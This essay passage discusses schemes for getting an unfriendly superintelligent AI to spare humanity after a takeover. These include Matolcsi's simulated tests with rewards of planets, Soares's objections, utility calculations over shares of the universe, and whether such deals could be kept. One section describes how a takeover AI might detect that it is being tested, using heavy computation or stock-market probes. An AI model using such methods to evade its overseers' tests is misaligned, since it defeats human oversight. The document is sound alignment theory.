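David Matolcsi's 2024 version replaces Nelson's threat with a reward. It would work as follows:

1. Humanity, or a civilisation like it, builds a friendly superintelligence and settles a large part of its universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. These need only be good enough to fool an AI that can take over a planet but has not yet built anything much cleverer than itself. If simulations don't work, the civilisation could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.
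3. When an unfriendly AI takes over one of these worlds, the civilisation watches what it does. To pass the test, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, then alter itself so that it will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. The AI must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and without trying to test this.
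5. If it passes, the civilisation reveals itself and gives the AI ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the best it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot rule out being in such a test, so it makes the same change to itself, binding itself to leave people alone. As it then conquers more of the universe, it becomes more confident that it is in the real world, because few simulators would create so much space, but it is already bound by the change.

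Matolcsi tentatively lists what he would give an AI in return for how it treated humanity. He would give the ten planets to an AI that left people alone, reduced in proportion to the number it killed during its takeover, but to no fewer than two if some population survived in freedom. He would also give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but kept them running as uploads, provided the uploads were conscious in the way that people are. He would give up to ten more planets for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to.

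He thinks this avoids the problem of defining a good future. The AI would have to predict what its judges would approve of, which resembles what it learned to do in training, and he asks only that it leave people alone.

Some AIs may want things that a decent civilisation would refuse to provide. If an AI loved hunting foxes, Matolcsi would offer it thirty planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. He admits that some goals would have no acceptable substitute, and an AI with such a goal would have no reason to spare anyone.

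### When a maximiser would accept

Let *p* be the chance that the maximiser is in a test, *P* the payment for passing, and *s* the share of the universe that it gives up if it is in the real world. The maximiser should accept if

*p* × *P* > (1 − *p*) × *s*

If it gives up one planet and the payment is ten, *p* must exceed one in eleven. When *p* is very small, the right-hand side is almost exactly *s*, so the expected payment must exceed the share given up.

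Suppose the chance is one in a thousand and the payment is one ten-millionth of a universe. The expected gain is then one part in ten billion, or about two galaxies' worth of paperclips. The maximiser would give up a planet, a star or a single galaxy for this. It would also accept a delay of just under six months, but not a full year, which by Ord's figure loses one part in five billion.

The table shows the smallest payment that the maximiser would accept for various shares.

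| What the maximiser gives up | If the chance of a test is one half | One in a thousand | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 star | 1,000 stars | 1 million stars |
| One galaxy | 1 galaxy | 1,000 galaxies | 1 million galaxies |
| A year's delay | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 5 million | 1 part in 5,000 |
| One millionth of the universe | 1 millionth | 1 thousandth | all of it |
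| Half the universe | half | impossible | impossible |

Matolcsi accepts that delay would probably matter more to the AI than the loss of a planet. He estimates that if aliens are expanding towards Earth from about 100 million light years away, a year's delay could lose the AI up to one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise reach. He thinks people would readily set aside one ten-millionth of their resources for payments like this. If the eight billion people alive today each owned an equal part of the universe, 800 of them could together provide that much. On those figures, the AI should accept if its chance of being in a test is above one in eleven.

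### Why the number of tests hardly matters

Running more simulations does not improve the civilisation's offer, because the same total must be divided among them. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, the rest lose to maximisers, and each success runs a single test that offers the maximiser one ten-millionth of the civilisation's universe. A maximiser then has a one in a thousand chance of being in a test, and will give up at most about one part in ten billion of its own universe. If each success instead runs a thousand tests, the chance rises to about one half, but each test can offer only one ten-billionth of a universe. The most that the maximiser will give up is still about one part in ten billion.

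A maximiser that wants real paperclips should therefore consider only the total payment and how often civilisations succeed, so Soares and Habryka think simulations add nothing to a plain acausal trade. Matolcsi agrees that the simulations wouldn't matter to an ideal maximiser, but he would still run many of them because the first AI to take over may not reason like one. An AI that ignored distant trading partners might still be cautious if it thought it was probably in a simulation.

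### Half a universe and a galaxy

Soares considered a similar scheme in his 2022 essay. The maximiser gives humanity half the universe, and humanity uses some of that half to run copies of the maximiser and reward those that behave well with 1% of the universe. The maximiser compares two totals:

- if it keeps everything: 1
- if it gives up half and earns the reward: 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51

Under this scheme, the maximiser keeps everything even if it is asked to give up less, because humanity can never give back more than it received. If the maximiser gave up a galaxy and received a fiftieth of a galaxy in return, it would still lose.

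In Matolcsi's scheme, worlds where humanity won compensate the maximiser. With the chance and amount of compensation used above, a maximiser that gives up one galaxy expects 1 − 5 × 10^-11 + 10^-10, which exceeds 1 by one galaxy's share. It still refuses to give up half, because it would expect only 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.501 even if the winners gave it their entire universe. Soares's comparison is therefore right about half the universe in both schemes, but in Matolcsi's a maximiser should agree to give up a galaxy.

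### Whether the AI could tell that it was in the real world

Soares argued in the same essay that a maximiser would know when it had reached the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and the AI could check this by solving problems that need heavy computation, such as factoring certain huge numbers. It could also make superintelligent trades on the stock market and watch the market's reaction, which would be hard to fake without simulating many human brains.

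This argument is strong against simulations run by people today, but weaker against a civilisation that controls billions of galaxies, tests only young AIs, and fails any AI that starts running such checks before it has bound itself.

Soares made a second argument when he discussed the proposal with Matolcsi in 2024. The simulators would not know which AIs had really arisen, so they would have to guess among an astronomical number of possible AIs. If a correct guess depended on *N* independent yes-or-no facts, only about one simulation in 2^*N* would match any particular real AI. An AI that found itself in the kind of world that physics really produces could therefore be almost certain that it was not in a simulation.

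Matolcsi replied that the AI knows just as little about what physics really produces. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed, and each one that does runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI should put its chance of being in a simulation at two thirds. The AI also knows how strong gravity is on its planet and how many eyes its makers have, but it cannot tell whether these facts are more typical of real worlds or simulated ones, so they should not change its estimate.

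The two agreed to bet $100 on the question and let judges decide, but Soares conceded the point while they were still settling the terms. He now accepted that the simulators could avoid guessing by waiting until a real alien species nearby was about to launch an unfriendly AI, then testing that AI. He also accepted that maximisers as a group would end up with more if they all took the offer, as long as they could not tell tests from reality. Another reader was unpersuaded and argued that an ideal reasoner would notice if its world was one that real physics would hardly ever produce. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool this way, but thought that testing the AIs of real aliens avoided the problem.

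A maximiser that knew it was in the real world might still give humanity a share, as in counterfactual mugging, but only if it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning this. Matolcsi's requirement that the AI commit itself early is meant to work also on agents that don't follow such a policy.

### Whether simulators would reward something else

Soares asked why anyone running a simulation would reward the AI for being kind to humans, rather than for pursuing its own goals well or for making corkscrews. Nelson had already listed this problem in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, where he said that other arguments about simulations could overwhelm his own in the AI's calculations, making its behaviour hard to predict or influence.

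The maximiser's incentive depends on the difference between the rewards for sparing humans and the rewards for harming them. In the example, sparing humans earns the maximiser two galaxies on average. If simulators who would give the same reward for harming humans were half as likely to be running the test as those who would reward sparing them, the net gain would fall to one galaxy. If the two kinds of simulator were equally likely, the maximiser would have no reason to spare anyone.

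The essay *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* describes how simulators might exploit an AI that takes them seriously. In its example, a machine built to make predictions concludes that it is probably in a simulation and gives whatever answer the most likely simulators want. As a result, the humans who trust it accept an unfair treaty with aliens. The essay adds that all simulators would share an interest in having people hand power to an AI that would work out what simulators want and provide it.

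Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans have more reason than anyone else to simulate Earth at this moment in its history. The AI could also read people's proposals and take them as evidence of what successful civilisations do. *Message to Any Future AI* argues that the AI reading it is probably inside a test of its benevolence to humans, which may itself be inside another test. Such messages make this kind of simulator easier to imagine, but they are only slight evidence that anyone will compensate the AI, because they take so little effort to write.

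### Reward or threat

Soares defines a threat as a commitment to make things worse for another agent, at some loss to yourself, to change its behaviour. He expects agents that use logical decision theory to ignore threats, because giving in would encourage others to make more. Nelson's scheme is hard to defend against the charge that it is a threat, since it involves creating an AI and then stopping it from reaching its goal. Nelson's 2012 list includes AIs that treat the scheme as coercion and either ignore it or retaliate.

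Under Matolcsi's offer, successful civilisations make extra paperclips if a paperclip maximiser accepts the deal. The offer is not a threat, because if the maximiser refuses, nobody destroys any paperclips or makes fewer than they would have made otherwise.

His terms for an AI that wants only to survive are harder to classify. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a friendly successor, give it a 50% chance if it merely left people alone, and at most 25% if it did neither. Suppose there is one simulated AI for every real one, a real AI is certain to survive, and all of them refuse to cooperate. An AI that cares about the total number of survivors would welcome the scheme, because it raises the expected number from 1 to 1.25 for each real AI, but one that cares about the average chance of survival would see it fall from 100% to 62.5% and might reasonably call that a threat.

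### Too many possible maximisers

A successful civilisation would not know which kind of AI had destroyed its less fortunate relatives. Soares points out that the winning AI might want paperclips in one world and giant gold obelisks in another. If there were a hundred possible goals, the civilisation would have to divide its payments among all of them, and a paperclip maximiser would get only a hundredth.

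But if the hundred goals are equally common, the paperclip maximiser also takes over only a hundredth of the failed worlds, so it gives up only a hundredth as much. Both sides of the calculation shrink by the same factor, so its decision does not change. Matolcsi makes this argument and suggests that a civilisation could learn how common each goal is by simulating how AIs come about.

The civilisation doesn't have to identify any particular AI, but its payments have to match the real mixture of goals. If it spent half its budget on goals that no real AI has, the goals that real AIs do have would receive only half as much. This is a more precise version of Dai's question about how trading partners would find one another. Nesov's suggestion that they trade in bulk was similar to Matolcsi's answer.

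### How often humanity succeeds

A lower rate of success requires a larger payment. Soares warns against confusing this rate with our uncertainty. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance of building a friendly AI because they don't know how hard the problem is. If it is very hard, humanity may fail in nearly every branch of history that starts from the present.

In his example, success requires 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, so it occurs in one branch out of 2^75. With that many failures for each success, the winners could give each failed world only about a twentieth of a star, even if they gave away every star in the universe.

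Matolcsi and Greenblatt reply that the winners could come from branches that separated from ours much earlier. Matolcsi suggests starting 200 years ago, and adds that if nothing people do now could affect more than one branch in 2^75, there would be little point in working on AI safety. Soares agrees that earlier coincidences could have changed much more. But people in a branch that separated long ago have less reason to care about us in particular, and they have many more failed civilisations to rescue.

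Greenblatt also suggests that aliens might rescue one another. He guesses that evolved species and their friendly AIs could control about half of all resources, but he thinks a much smaller fraction, such as a thousandth, might be enough to prevent total slaughter. The arrangement would work like insurance. No species knows beforehand whether it will succeed, so each could decide to help those that fail if it succeeds. Soares thinks successful species would have to give up a lot to provide this insurance, because species would tend to fail for the same reasons.

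The civilisation could also make its tests more persuasive. Matolcsi suggests simulating people who are worse at cooperating than real people, so that an AI that takes over from incompetent humans suspects that more capable humans are watching. The simulated universe could be small, to suggest that the simulators own a much larger one. He also considers interfering with the AI's estimate of how often humans succeed, but is unsure whether this would be ethical.

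### Whether the winners would pay

One objection is that a friendly civilisation that wants more flourishing lives can create them in its own universe without paying a maximiser in another. Soares adds that it is most convenient to make paperclips in a maximiser's universe and to do good in a friendly civilisation's.

The objection is decisive for anyone with linear utility. Suppose humanity succeeds in one world out of ten and wants a galaxy in each of the other nine. The maximisers will agree only if the successful world gives up more than nine galaxies in return. Humanity therefore gives up more than it gains across all ten worlds, even before counting the resources it uses for any simulations. When both sides have linear utility, a trade can benefit both only if one of them can make what the other wants unusually efficiently.

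If humanity's utility is satiable, it should be eager to make this trade. Suppose its utility is *s*/(*s* + *g*), the formula introduced at the start. Gaining one galaxy in each of the nine failed worlds raises its utility there from 0 to 0.5, while giving up ten of its 20 billion galaxies in the successful world lowers its utility there by less than 10^-19.

Matolcsi counts himself as partly satiable. He has some sympathy with the utilitarian view that the trade is a bad deal, but he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. He thinks people like him could make the trade with their own resources, without the utilitarians' agreement. He also accuses Soares and Yudkowsky of inconsistency, because they warn parents that AI will kill their children but seem unwilling to commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to reducing that risk.

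Habryka answers that the trade only moves resources between worlds. If humanity fails in every world, nobody has resources to offer, and if it succeeds in some, each rescue uses resources from those worlds. People who want as much of the universe as possible should therefore still work on building friendly AI, as Nesov said in 2010. This is compatible with Matolcsi's claim, since a trade that gains no galaxies overall can still save the people on Earth.

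Dai doubts that anyone alive today can bind the future people who would have to give up resources. A child who swore to spend all his future wealth on comic books, Dai argues, would ignore the promise as an adult. Matolcsi thinks the adult would probably keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on toys. Dai replies that people give up small sums easily because they run out of good uses for money, whereas future utilitarians might have good uses for everything in their universe.

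Nelson calls this the credibility gap. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he suggests that people might keep a vague promise trivially, satisfying its wording without affecting any AI. One commenter on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a similar proposal, argues that a powerful civilisation that has already solved its alignment problem has no reason to run such tests. Creating worlds of people who might suffer could also be wrong. Matolcsi would prefer to fill them with actors or figures with no inner life, and would otherwise give everyone in them an afterlife good enough that they are glad to have existed.

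Another reader replied to Dai that the AI would not know whether the winners would keep their promise either. If it gave them an even chance of doing so, the expected payment in the example would fall from two galaxies to one, which is still much more than a planet. The scheme therefore needs little trust when humanity asks only for Earth, but would need far more to secure a galaxy. Like slight concern, the promise of a few planets would be too weak to stop an AI from killing billions of people if that helped it take over.

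### Selling stored minds

Soares thinks there is a simpler hope, which needs no simulations or unusual decision theory. A maximiser that killed everyone might first scan their brains and keep the scans in case it later met aliens who wanted them. Friendly aliens at the edge of its territory could buy the scans with matter or paperclips, then bring the people back and give them somewhere to live.

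Storing the scans would probably be worthwhile even if a sale was unlikely. If the maximiser thought it had a one in a thousand chance of selling them for a star, the expected return would be about 10^27 kilograms of matter, or more than 150 Earths. But at Ord's rate, each second of delay would lose roughly 9,500 stars, so it would have to scan people without slowing its expansion at all. With the same chance of selling the scans for a whole galaxy, a delay of almost three hours would still be worthwhile.

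After his discussion with Matolcsi, Soares concluded that the tests are much the same as a direct purchase. In a test, aliens hide from an AI and give it two stars if it has left one star to its makers. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers the other. Maximisers that expected to meet such buyers would have a reason to keep copies of the people they killed.

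Some buyers would be acting on an agreement to rescue those who would have rescued them. Soares had thought such buyers would be vanishingly rare but admitted that he was wrong. He still expects many aliens to buy human minds out of kindness, or for reasons no human would understand, so he thinks the resulting future for people would more likely be strange than nice. If humanity existed only as files for sale, he would still say that the AI had killed everyone.

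The maximiser would give humanity no territory under this arrangement. People would live on whatever civilisations elsewhere chose to give them, and the rest of the reachable universe would still become paperclips.

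## How much a small share is worth

Humanity might get a few galaxies if the paperclip maximiser cares slightly about humans or is offered something from elsewhere in return. A strong bargaining position might get humanity 1% of the universe or more. Nesov argued that if an AI's preferences differed even slightly from ours, we would lose value on an astronomical scale. In 2010 Shulman replied that this depends on something like a utilitarian view, on which value adds up, and asked whether getting the whole reachable universe would be a hundred times better than getting 1% of it. If extra resources do less and less for human aims, a small share could be enough.

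### Three utility functions

The table shows the utility of humanity's share under three utility functions, scaled so that the whole reachable universe has a utility of 100%. Linear utility equals the share, and square-root utility equals its square root. Logarithmic utility is the logarithm of the number of stars humanity holds, divided by the logarithm of 2 × 10^21, the total number of stars. On this function, one star has a utility of zero, and every tenfold increase adds 4.7 percentage points, whether from one star to ten or from a tenth of the universe to all of it.

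| Humanity's share | Linear | Square root | Logarithm from one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One half | 50% | 71% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 72% |
| One galaxy | 0.000000005% | 0.0007% | 52% |
| One star | almost nothing | almost nothing | 0% |

The whole universe is worth 100 times as much as 1% of it under linear utility, 10 times as much under square-root utility, and 1.1 times as much under logarithmic utility.

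Suppose a friendly agent can take 1% of the universe for certain or gamble on getting all of it, ending up with a single star if it fails. By the same figures, it should gamble if its chance of success is above 1% under linear utility, 10% under square-root utility, and 91% under logarithmic utility. If the safe option is one galaxy instead, the thresholds fall to one in 20 billion, about one in 141,000, and 52%.

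The logarithmic scores depend heavily on where the count begins. If it begins at one galaxy, 1% of the universe scores 81% and a single galaxy scores zero. If it begins at one kilogram, with Ord's total of 10^53 kilograms, 1% scores 96% and one galaxy scores 81%. Any claim that a galaxy gives humanity half of what it could hope for therefore assumes a particular amount that counts as almost nothing.

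Shulman suggested comparing the gain from moving from no AI to a small share with the gain from moving from a small share to a large one. If humanity would keep one star without AI, then under logarithmic utility, moving from one star to 1% of the universe is worth almost ten times as much as moving from 1% to all of it. Under linear utility, the second move is worth 99 times as much as the first.

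The choice of utility function could change which plan humanity should prefer. Suppose one plan has a 40% chance of getting everything and otherwise gets a single star, while another has a 30% chance of everything and otherwise gets 1%. The first plan scores 40% under all three functions. The second scores 30.7% under linear utility, 37% under the square root and 93% under the logarithm. Under the logarithm, the second plan is still better even if its fallback has only a one in six chance of happening.

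### Ordinary wants and Drexler's argument

Most of what people want for themselves takes few resources by the standards of a galaxy. They want health, company, safety, interesting things to do, and the same for their children. Bostrom calls an aim resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can fulfil it, unlike aims that always require more.

Some moral theories also imply that a small share could be enough. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the field, describes person-affecting views, which deny that we have any reason to add happy lives to the world for their own sake. On such a view, once existing people have everything that is good for them, filling another billion galaxies with happy people does no further good. The average view judges a population by its average well-being, so a larger population is no better than a smaller one with the same average.

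Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses diminishing returns to argue that rivals have less reason to fight when they expect to become vastly richer. He compares two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources with two who expect the stock to grow a thousandfold. Suppose each starts with half and has logarithmic utility. With a fixed stock, an actor that raises its share from 50% to 90% gains ln 1.8, or 0.59, and the other loses 1.61. If the stock grows a thousandfold, an actor gains ln 1000, or 6.91, by keeping its half and 7.50 by taking 90%. Taking the larger share adds only 8.5% to the gain, so the attempt isn't worth making if it adds more than about an 8% risk of missing the growth altogether.

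But the step from 50% to 90% is worth 0.59 in both cases. Growth makes that step smaller only relative to what each actor gains anyway. Drexler discusses this in a footnote. A logarithm treats doubling an income of $100,000 as equal to doubling one of $100 million, but most people earning $100,000 would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's circumstances when they choose, and says his argument holds only if they face the whole expansion as a single decision. If they approached it as a series of small steps, they might fight over each one.

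Drexler also notes that rivals may want status or power over others, and growth does less to satisfy those wants. His argument doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which would make 80% more paperclips with 90% of the universe than with half. But it suggests why a human negotiator might accept a poor split. For someone who starts with one star and has logarithmic utility, getting 90% of the universe instead of half increases the gain in utility by only about 1%.

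### Astronomical waste

The total view, also in *Population Ethics*, judges a population by the total well-being it contains. Twice as many galaxies can hold twice as many equally happy lives, so on this view the whole universe is worth a hundred times as much as 1% of it. Accepting 1% would mean giving up 9.9 × 10^57 of the 10^58 simulated lives in Bostrom's estimate. He has called such losses astronomical waste, and in 2003 he cited an estimate that each century of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least 10^46 potential lives.

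People who reject the total view may still have to act as if value were linear. On the average view, it matters how many lives exist that humanity cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that our biosphere may be one of many, perhaps infinitely many. Let *B* be the number of lives elsewhere, *b* their average well-being, and *n* the number of lives that humanity adds, each with well-being *w*. Adding them changes the average by

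*n* × (*w* − *b*) / (*B* + *n*)

If *B* is much larger than *n*, the rise in the average is nearly proportional to *n*. With 10^62 lives elsewhere, 10^58 happier-than-average lives raise the average almost exactly a hundred times as much as 10^56 do. If nobody lives elsewhere, the average is *w* in both cases, so the larger share adds nothing to it.

A weak desire can also become important once someone is rich enough. Suppose a person values *x* galaxies for private use at ln(1 + *x*), and each galaxy devoted to some cause at 0.001. The first private galaxy is worth about 700 times as much as the first one for the cause. But the 1,000th is worth no more than one given to the cause, so they keep about 999 and give away the rest. If they control 200 million galaxies, the cause contributes nearly all of their utility. With 20 billion, their utility is almost exactly a hundred times as high.

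Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues more generally that as people become enormously rich, they will spend most of their resources on whichever desire is slowest to satisfy. Forethought warns that this desire need not be altruistic. Someone might want to collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or own more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. Wealth has not made people very generous so far. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

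The argument applies to anyone with even one desire that no amount of resources would fully satisfy and that keeps the same weight however rich they become. Few people have had reason to find out whether they have such a desire. Shulman's question is therefore partly about what people would come to want, and their present wants are only a rough guide to that.

### When humans divide their own share

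If a negotiator wins 1% of the universe for humanity, people with very different values will have to divide those 200 million galaxies among themselves. A thousand groups that each wanted one galaxy would together take only one part in 200,000 of that share, leaving the rest to people who always want more. Forethought therefore recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to people whose views are easy to satisfy, which would bring many of them close to the best future they can imagine.

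It also predicts that trade will work well between people who value different places or times, or who differ in how much risk they will take. For example, someone who cares most about our own solar system could trade with someone who doesn't mind how far away their galaxies are, and someone who wants resources soon, to help people alive now, could trade with someone who can wait.

Some uses of resources serve both sides. In an example from Forethought, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom agree to create a society of beings with both. If that society achieved 90% of what each group could get by using all the resources for its own ideal, both groups would do better than under an equal split, which would give each 50%.

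People who appear to agree may gain less from trade than people who obviously disagree. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other. Each might do better by trading with Claudia.

Groups with linear values usually gain little from trading with each other, so how well each does depends mainly on how much it started with. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of the people with linear values. If resources were divided in the same proportion, altruists would control 1% of what linear groups received, and they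 would disagree among themselves about how to use it.

Linear values therefore don't guarantee that a large human share will be worth much. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%. If people used the whole universe that badly, a perfectly used 1% share would be worth between a tenth and a fifth as much as the whole. But they would probably waste most of a small share too, and if they wasted the same proportion of it, the whole universe would be worth a hundred times as much as the 1% share.

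Threats could do more damage to a small share than to a large one. Suppose value is linear, and a unit of resources used to carry out a threat does ten times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If humanity has 1% of the universe and someone uses 0.1% of the universe to carry out threats, the harm cancels out the good. If humanity had the other 99.9%, the same threats would remove only about 1% of its value.

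Satiable values don't protect against this if good and bad things count separately. If the value that good things can add is capped, and the value that bad things can subtract has an equal or higher cap, Forethought expects a future society to reach both caps, which would make its total value zero at best. If people can prevent such threats, most of the possible value is likely to be lost only on the linear views.

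### A ceiling on value

The utility functions in the table assume that it doesn't matter what humanity does with each star. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a theory on which the value of resources depends on how varied their uses are. It compares a universe full of wonderful and very different lives with one full of copies of the happiest life. On most theories that judge a population by its well-being alone, including the total and average views, the universe of copies is better. Forethought finds this hard to accept, and likens choosing the copies to choosing to relive one perfect moment for ever.

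The theory arranges every possible kind of experience in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience brightens its own spot and a small area around it, in proportion to how good it is. The first few experiences of a kind make their spot much brighter, but later ones add less and less, and no spot can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of the universe is the total brightness from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones. In a simplified version with nine spots, copies of one kind of experience can never bring the total above 6, while a varied universe can get arbitrarily close to 9.

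Total achievable value is therefore bounded, which rules out fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs any guaranteed good. If the best possible universe has value 1 and a galaxy of varied lives has value 0.2, nobody should exchange the galaxy for a less than 20% chance of even the best universe.

Whether 1% of the universe would be nearly enough depends on how much it takes to fill the landscape. Suppose there are *k* separate regions and humanity spreads its experiences evenly over them. Let *R* be the total number of experiences divided by the number needed to bring one region to half its maximum brightness. If each region's brightness follows the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), which Forethought uses in its simplified version, where *x* is the region's share of *R*, the total value is *kR*/(*R* + *k*). When *R* is small compared with *k*, the total is close to *R*,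 so value grows almost linearly with resources. When *R* is much larger than *k*, the total is close to *k* and more resources add almost nothing.

Forethought suggests that the landscape should have at least trillions of trillions of regions, and gives the example of a kind of experience that needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to its maximum value. With 10^24 regions and 10^36 copies for each, getting halfway everywhere would take 10^60 experiences. If each of the 10^58 lives the universe could hold counted as one experience, value would still be almost linear, and the whole universe would be worth 99 times as much as 1% of it. If each second of an 80-year life counted separately, there would be about 2.5 × 10^67 experiences, and the whole universe would be better than 1% of it by only about four parts in a million.

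These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a small share may not be enough even if value has a ceiling. MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Saturation View*, a reply to readers of the draft. He says that even a joyful and diverse future might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were variations on human ones, with no alien or artificial forms of life.

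Readers of Forethought's newsletter object that an infinite universe might already contain every kind of experience infinitely many times. Every region would then be at its maximum, and nothing anyone did here could make the universe better or worse. The draft accepts that this follows if infinity works in the usual way, but proposes using hyperreal numbers instead. These include infinitely small quantities, so another happy life would still add an infinitely small amount of value.

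With that repair, the answer to Shulman's question is that the whole universe is once again a hundred times better than 1% of it, although both improvements are infinitely small. This is because, on the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), adding *n* experiences to a region that already has an infinite number *H* raises the value by about *n*/*H*², which is proportional to *n*.

The draft describes its treatment of suffering as its greatest weakness. If there is a limit to how much suffering can count too, then in a universe that already contains enough of it, adding any amount of similar suffering makes things only slightly worse, and one barely happy new life could outweigh all the suffering added. If there is no limit, fanaticism returns, because a tiny risk of enough suffering outweighs any good future.

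### Wei Dai's two arguments about other worlds

Dai argued in reply to Shulman in 2010 that diminishing returns should not apply across possible worlds. A friendly AI with more of this universe could trade for more shares of universes that maximisers had won. Those shares would keep their full value even if humanity already had plenty here, because under the rules of expected utility, what you want to happen if a coin lands tails cannot depend on what you would have received if it had landed heads.

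Suppose humanity's utility in each world is *s*/(*s* + *g*), the satiable function introduced at the start. Without trade, having the whole universe is better than having 1% of it by about five parts in a billion. Now suppose there are tens of billions of equally likely worlds in which humanity lost everything, and that the maximiser in each will give humanity one galaxy there in exchange for slightly more than one galaxy here. A friendly AI with 200 million galaxies could make this trade with almost 200 million worlds, raising humanity's utility in each from 0 to 0.5. With 20 billion galaxies, it could trade with almost 20 billion worlds. People who would be satisfied with a few galaxies in any one world should therefore want the friendly AI to have every galaxy in this one.

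This requires many failed worlds for each success. If humanity failed in only nine worlds for every one in which it succeeded, a friendly AI could trade about 180 of its own galaxies, less than 1% of one universe, for twenty in each of the nine. The argument also assumes that only one of these worlds is real. If they all exist, someone can care less about the next galaxy because there are already so many happy ones elsewhere, as on the saturation view, without violating the rules of expected utility.

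Wei Dai's second argument, from 2014 and restated in Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), supports the opposite conclusion. People with linear values care more about what happens in larger universes. Before they knew the size of their own universe, they should have been willing to trade influence in a small universe for more influence in a large one. Dai suggests that they might now behave as though they had made that trade.

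The deal is easier to picture as a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely a person thinks it is to be true. Suppose half the delegates have linear values and half have satiable ones. They think their universe is equally likely to be the size of ours or a million times larger. Each bloc's influence is worth its fraction of the votes times what the bloc thinks is at stake.

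The linear delegates offer to give up all their votes if the universe is small, in return for one extra percentage point of the votes if it is large. Taking the small universe as the unit, they expect to lose 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and gain 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 5,000. The satiable delegates give up almost nothing they care about in the large universe and gain full control of the small one, where they take the certain 1%.

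Nobody made this deal, and Dai accepts that a total utilitarian might not feel bound by it. Even someone who thinks all of our universe is a hundred times better than 1% of it might reject the deal, if they value the fraction of the universe that goes well rather than the amount. For them the large universe matters no more than the small one, so they would not give up half the votes in one for a single percentage point in the other.

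In the 2018 essay, Dai also looks for ways that people here could affect larger universes. For example, our universe might be a simulation inside a richer one, and we might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer, or the simulators might let us out. A superintelligence descended from humanity could use part of the universe's resources to search for such possibilities.

If most of the value humanity can access is in larger universes, the size of its share of this universe may matter less than whether it can think clearly and act freely. A single galaxy might be enough for the thinking, though Dai's trades would still require something to sell. Dai is unsure whether the idea resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets money from you by promising a fantastic reward, even though you think the promise is almost certainly a lie.

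### What uncertainty about values does to the answer

Many people find both linear and satiable values plausible. Someone who gave even odds to linear and logarithmic utility might average the columns of the table. A 1% share would then be worth 46% as much as the whole universe, and a single galaxy 26%. This person should give up a guaranteed 1% share for a gamble on everything if the chance of success was above 46%.

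That average assumes the whole universe is equally important on both views, which neither view implies. We could instead assume that the first star is worth the same on both. If it is worth 1, the whole universe is worth 2 × 10^21 on the linear view and about 71 on the logarithmic view (using the logarithm of one plus the number of stars, so that having none scores zero). The linear view then determines almost every choice, even for someone 99% sure it is wrong, so 1% of the universe is worth about 1% of the whole. There is no agreed way to decide which comparison is right.

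A moral parliament doesn't need a common scale, because its delegates can bargain. Suppose humanity has 1% of the universe for certain but could stake it on a 5% chance of everything. The linear delegates want to gamble, but the satiable ones would rather keep the 1%. If humanity can stake part of its holdings for a proportional part of the prize, it could keep 2 million of its 200 million galaxies and stake the rest. The linear delegates then expect 4.96% of the universe, compared with 5% from staking all the galaxies and 1% from staking none. For delegates with the utility *s*/(*s* + *g*), the galaxies held back guarantee 99.99995% of everything they want. Delegates with logarithmic utility lose more, with their expected score falling from 91% to 82%.

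This compromise works only if humanity can keep part of its share out of the gamble. That may not be possible in a war, because a victorious maximiser could take the 2 million galaxies as well.

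## Whether a deal to share the universe could be kept

A share of the universe is worth something to humanity only if the maximiser keeps leaving it alone. The bargains described earlier rest on the assumption that both sides would keep them. To explain wars between states, political scientists have studied why parties to a bargain might break it.

### Why rational states fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight if both would do better to divide the prize, as in Tomasik's argument. He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still go to war. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and a motive to mislead the other about it. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but cannot trust each other to keep it.

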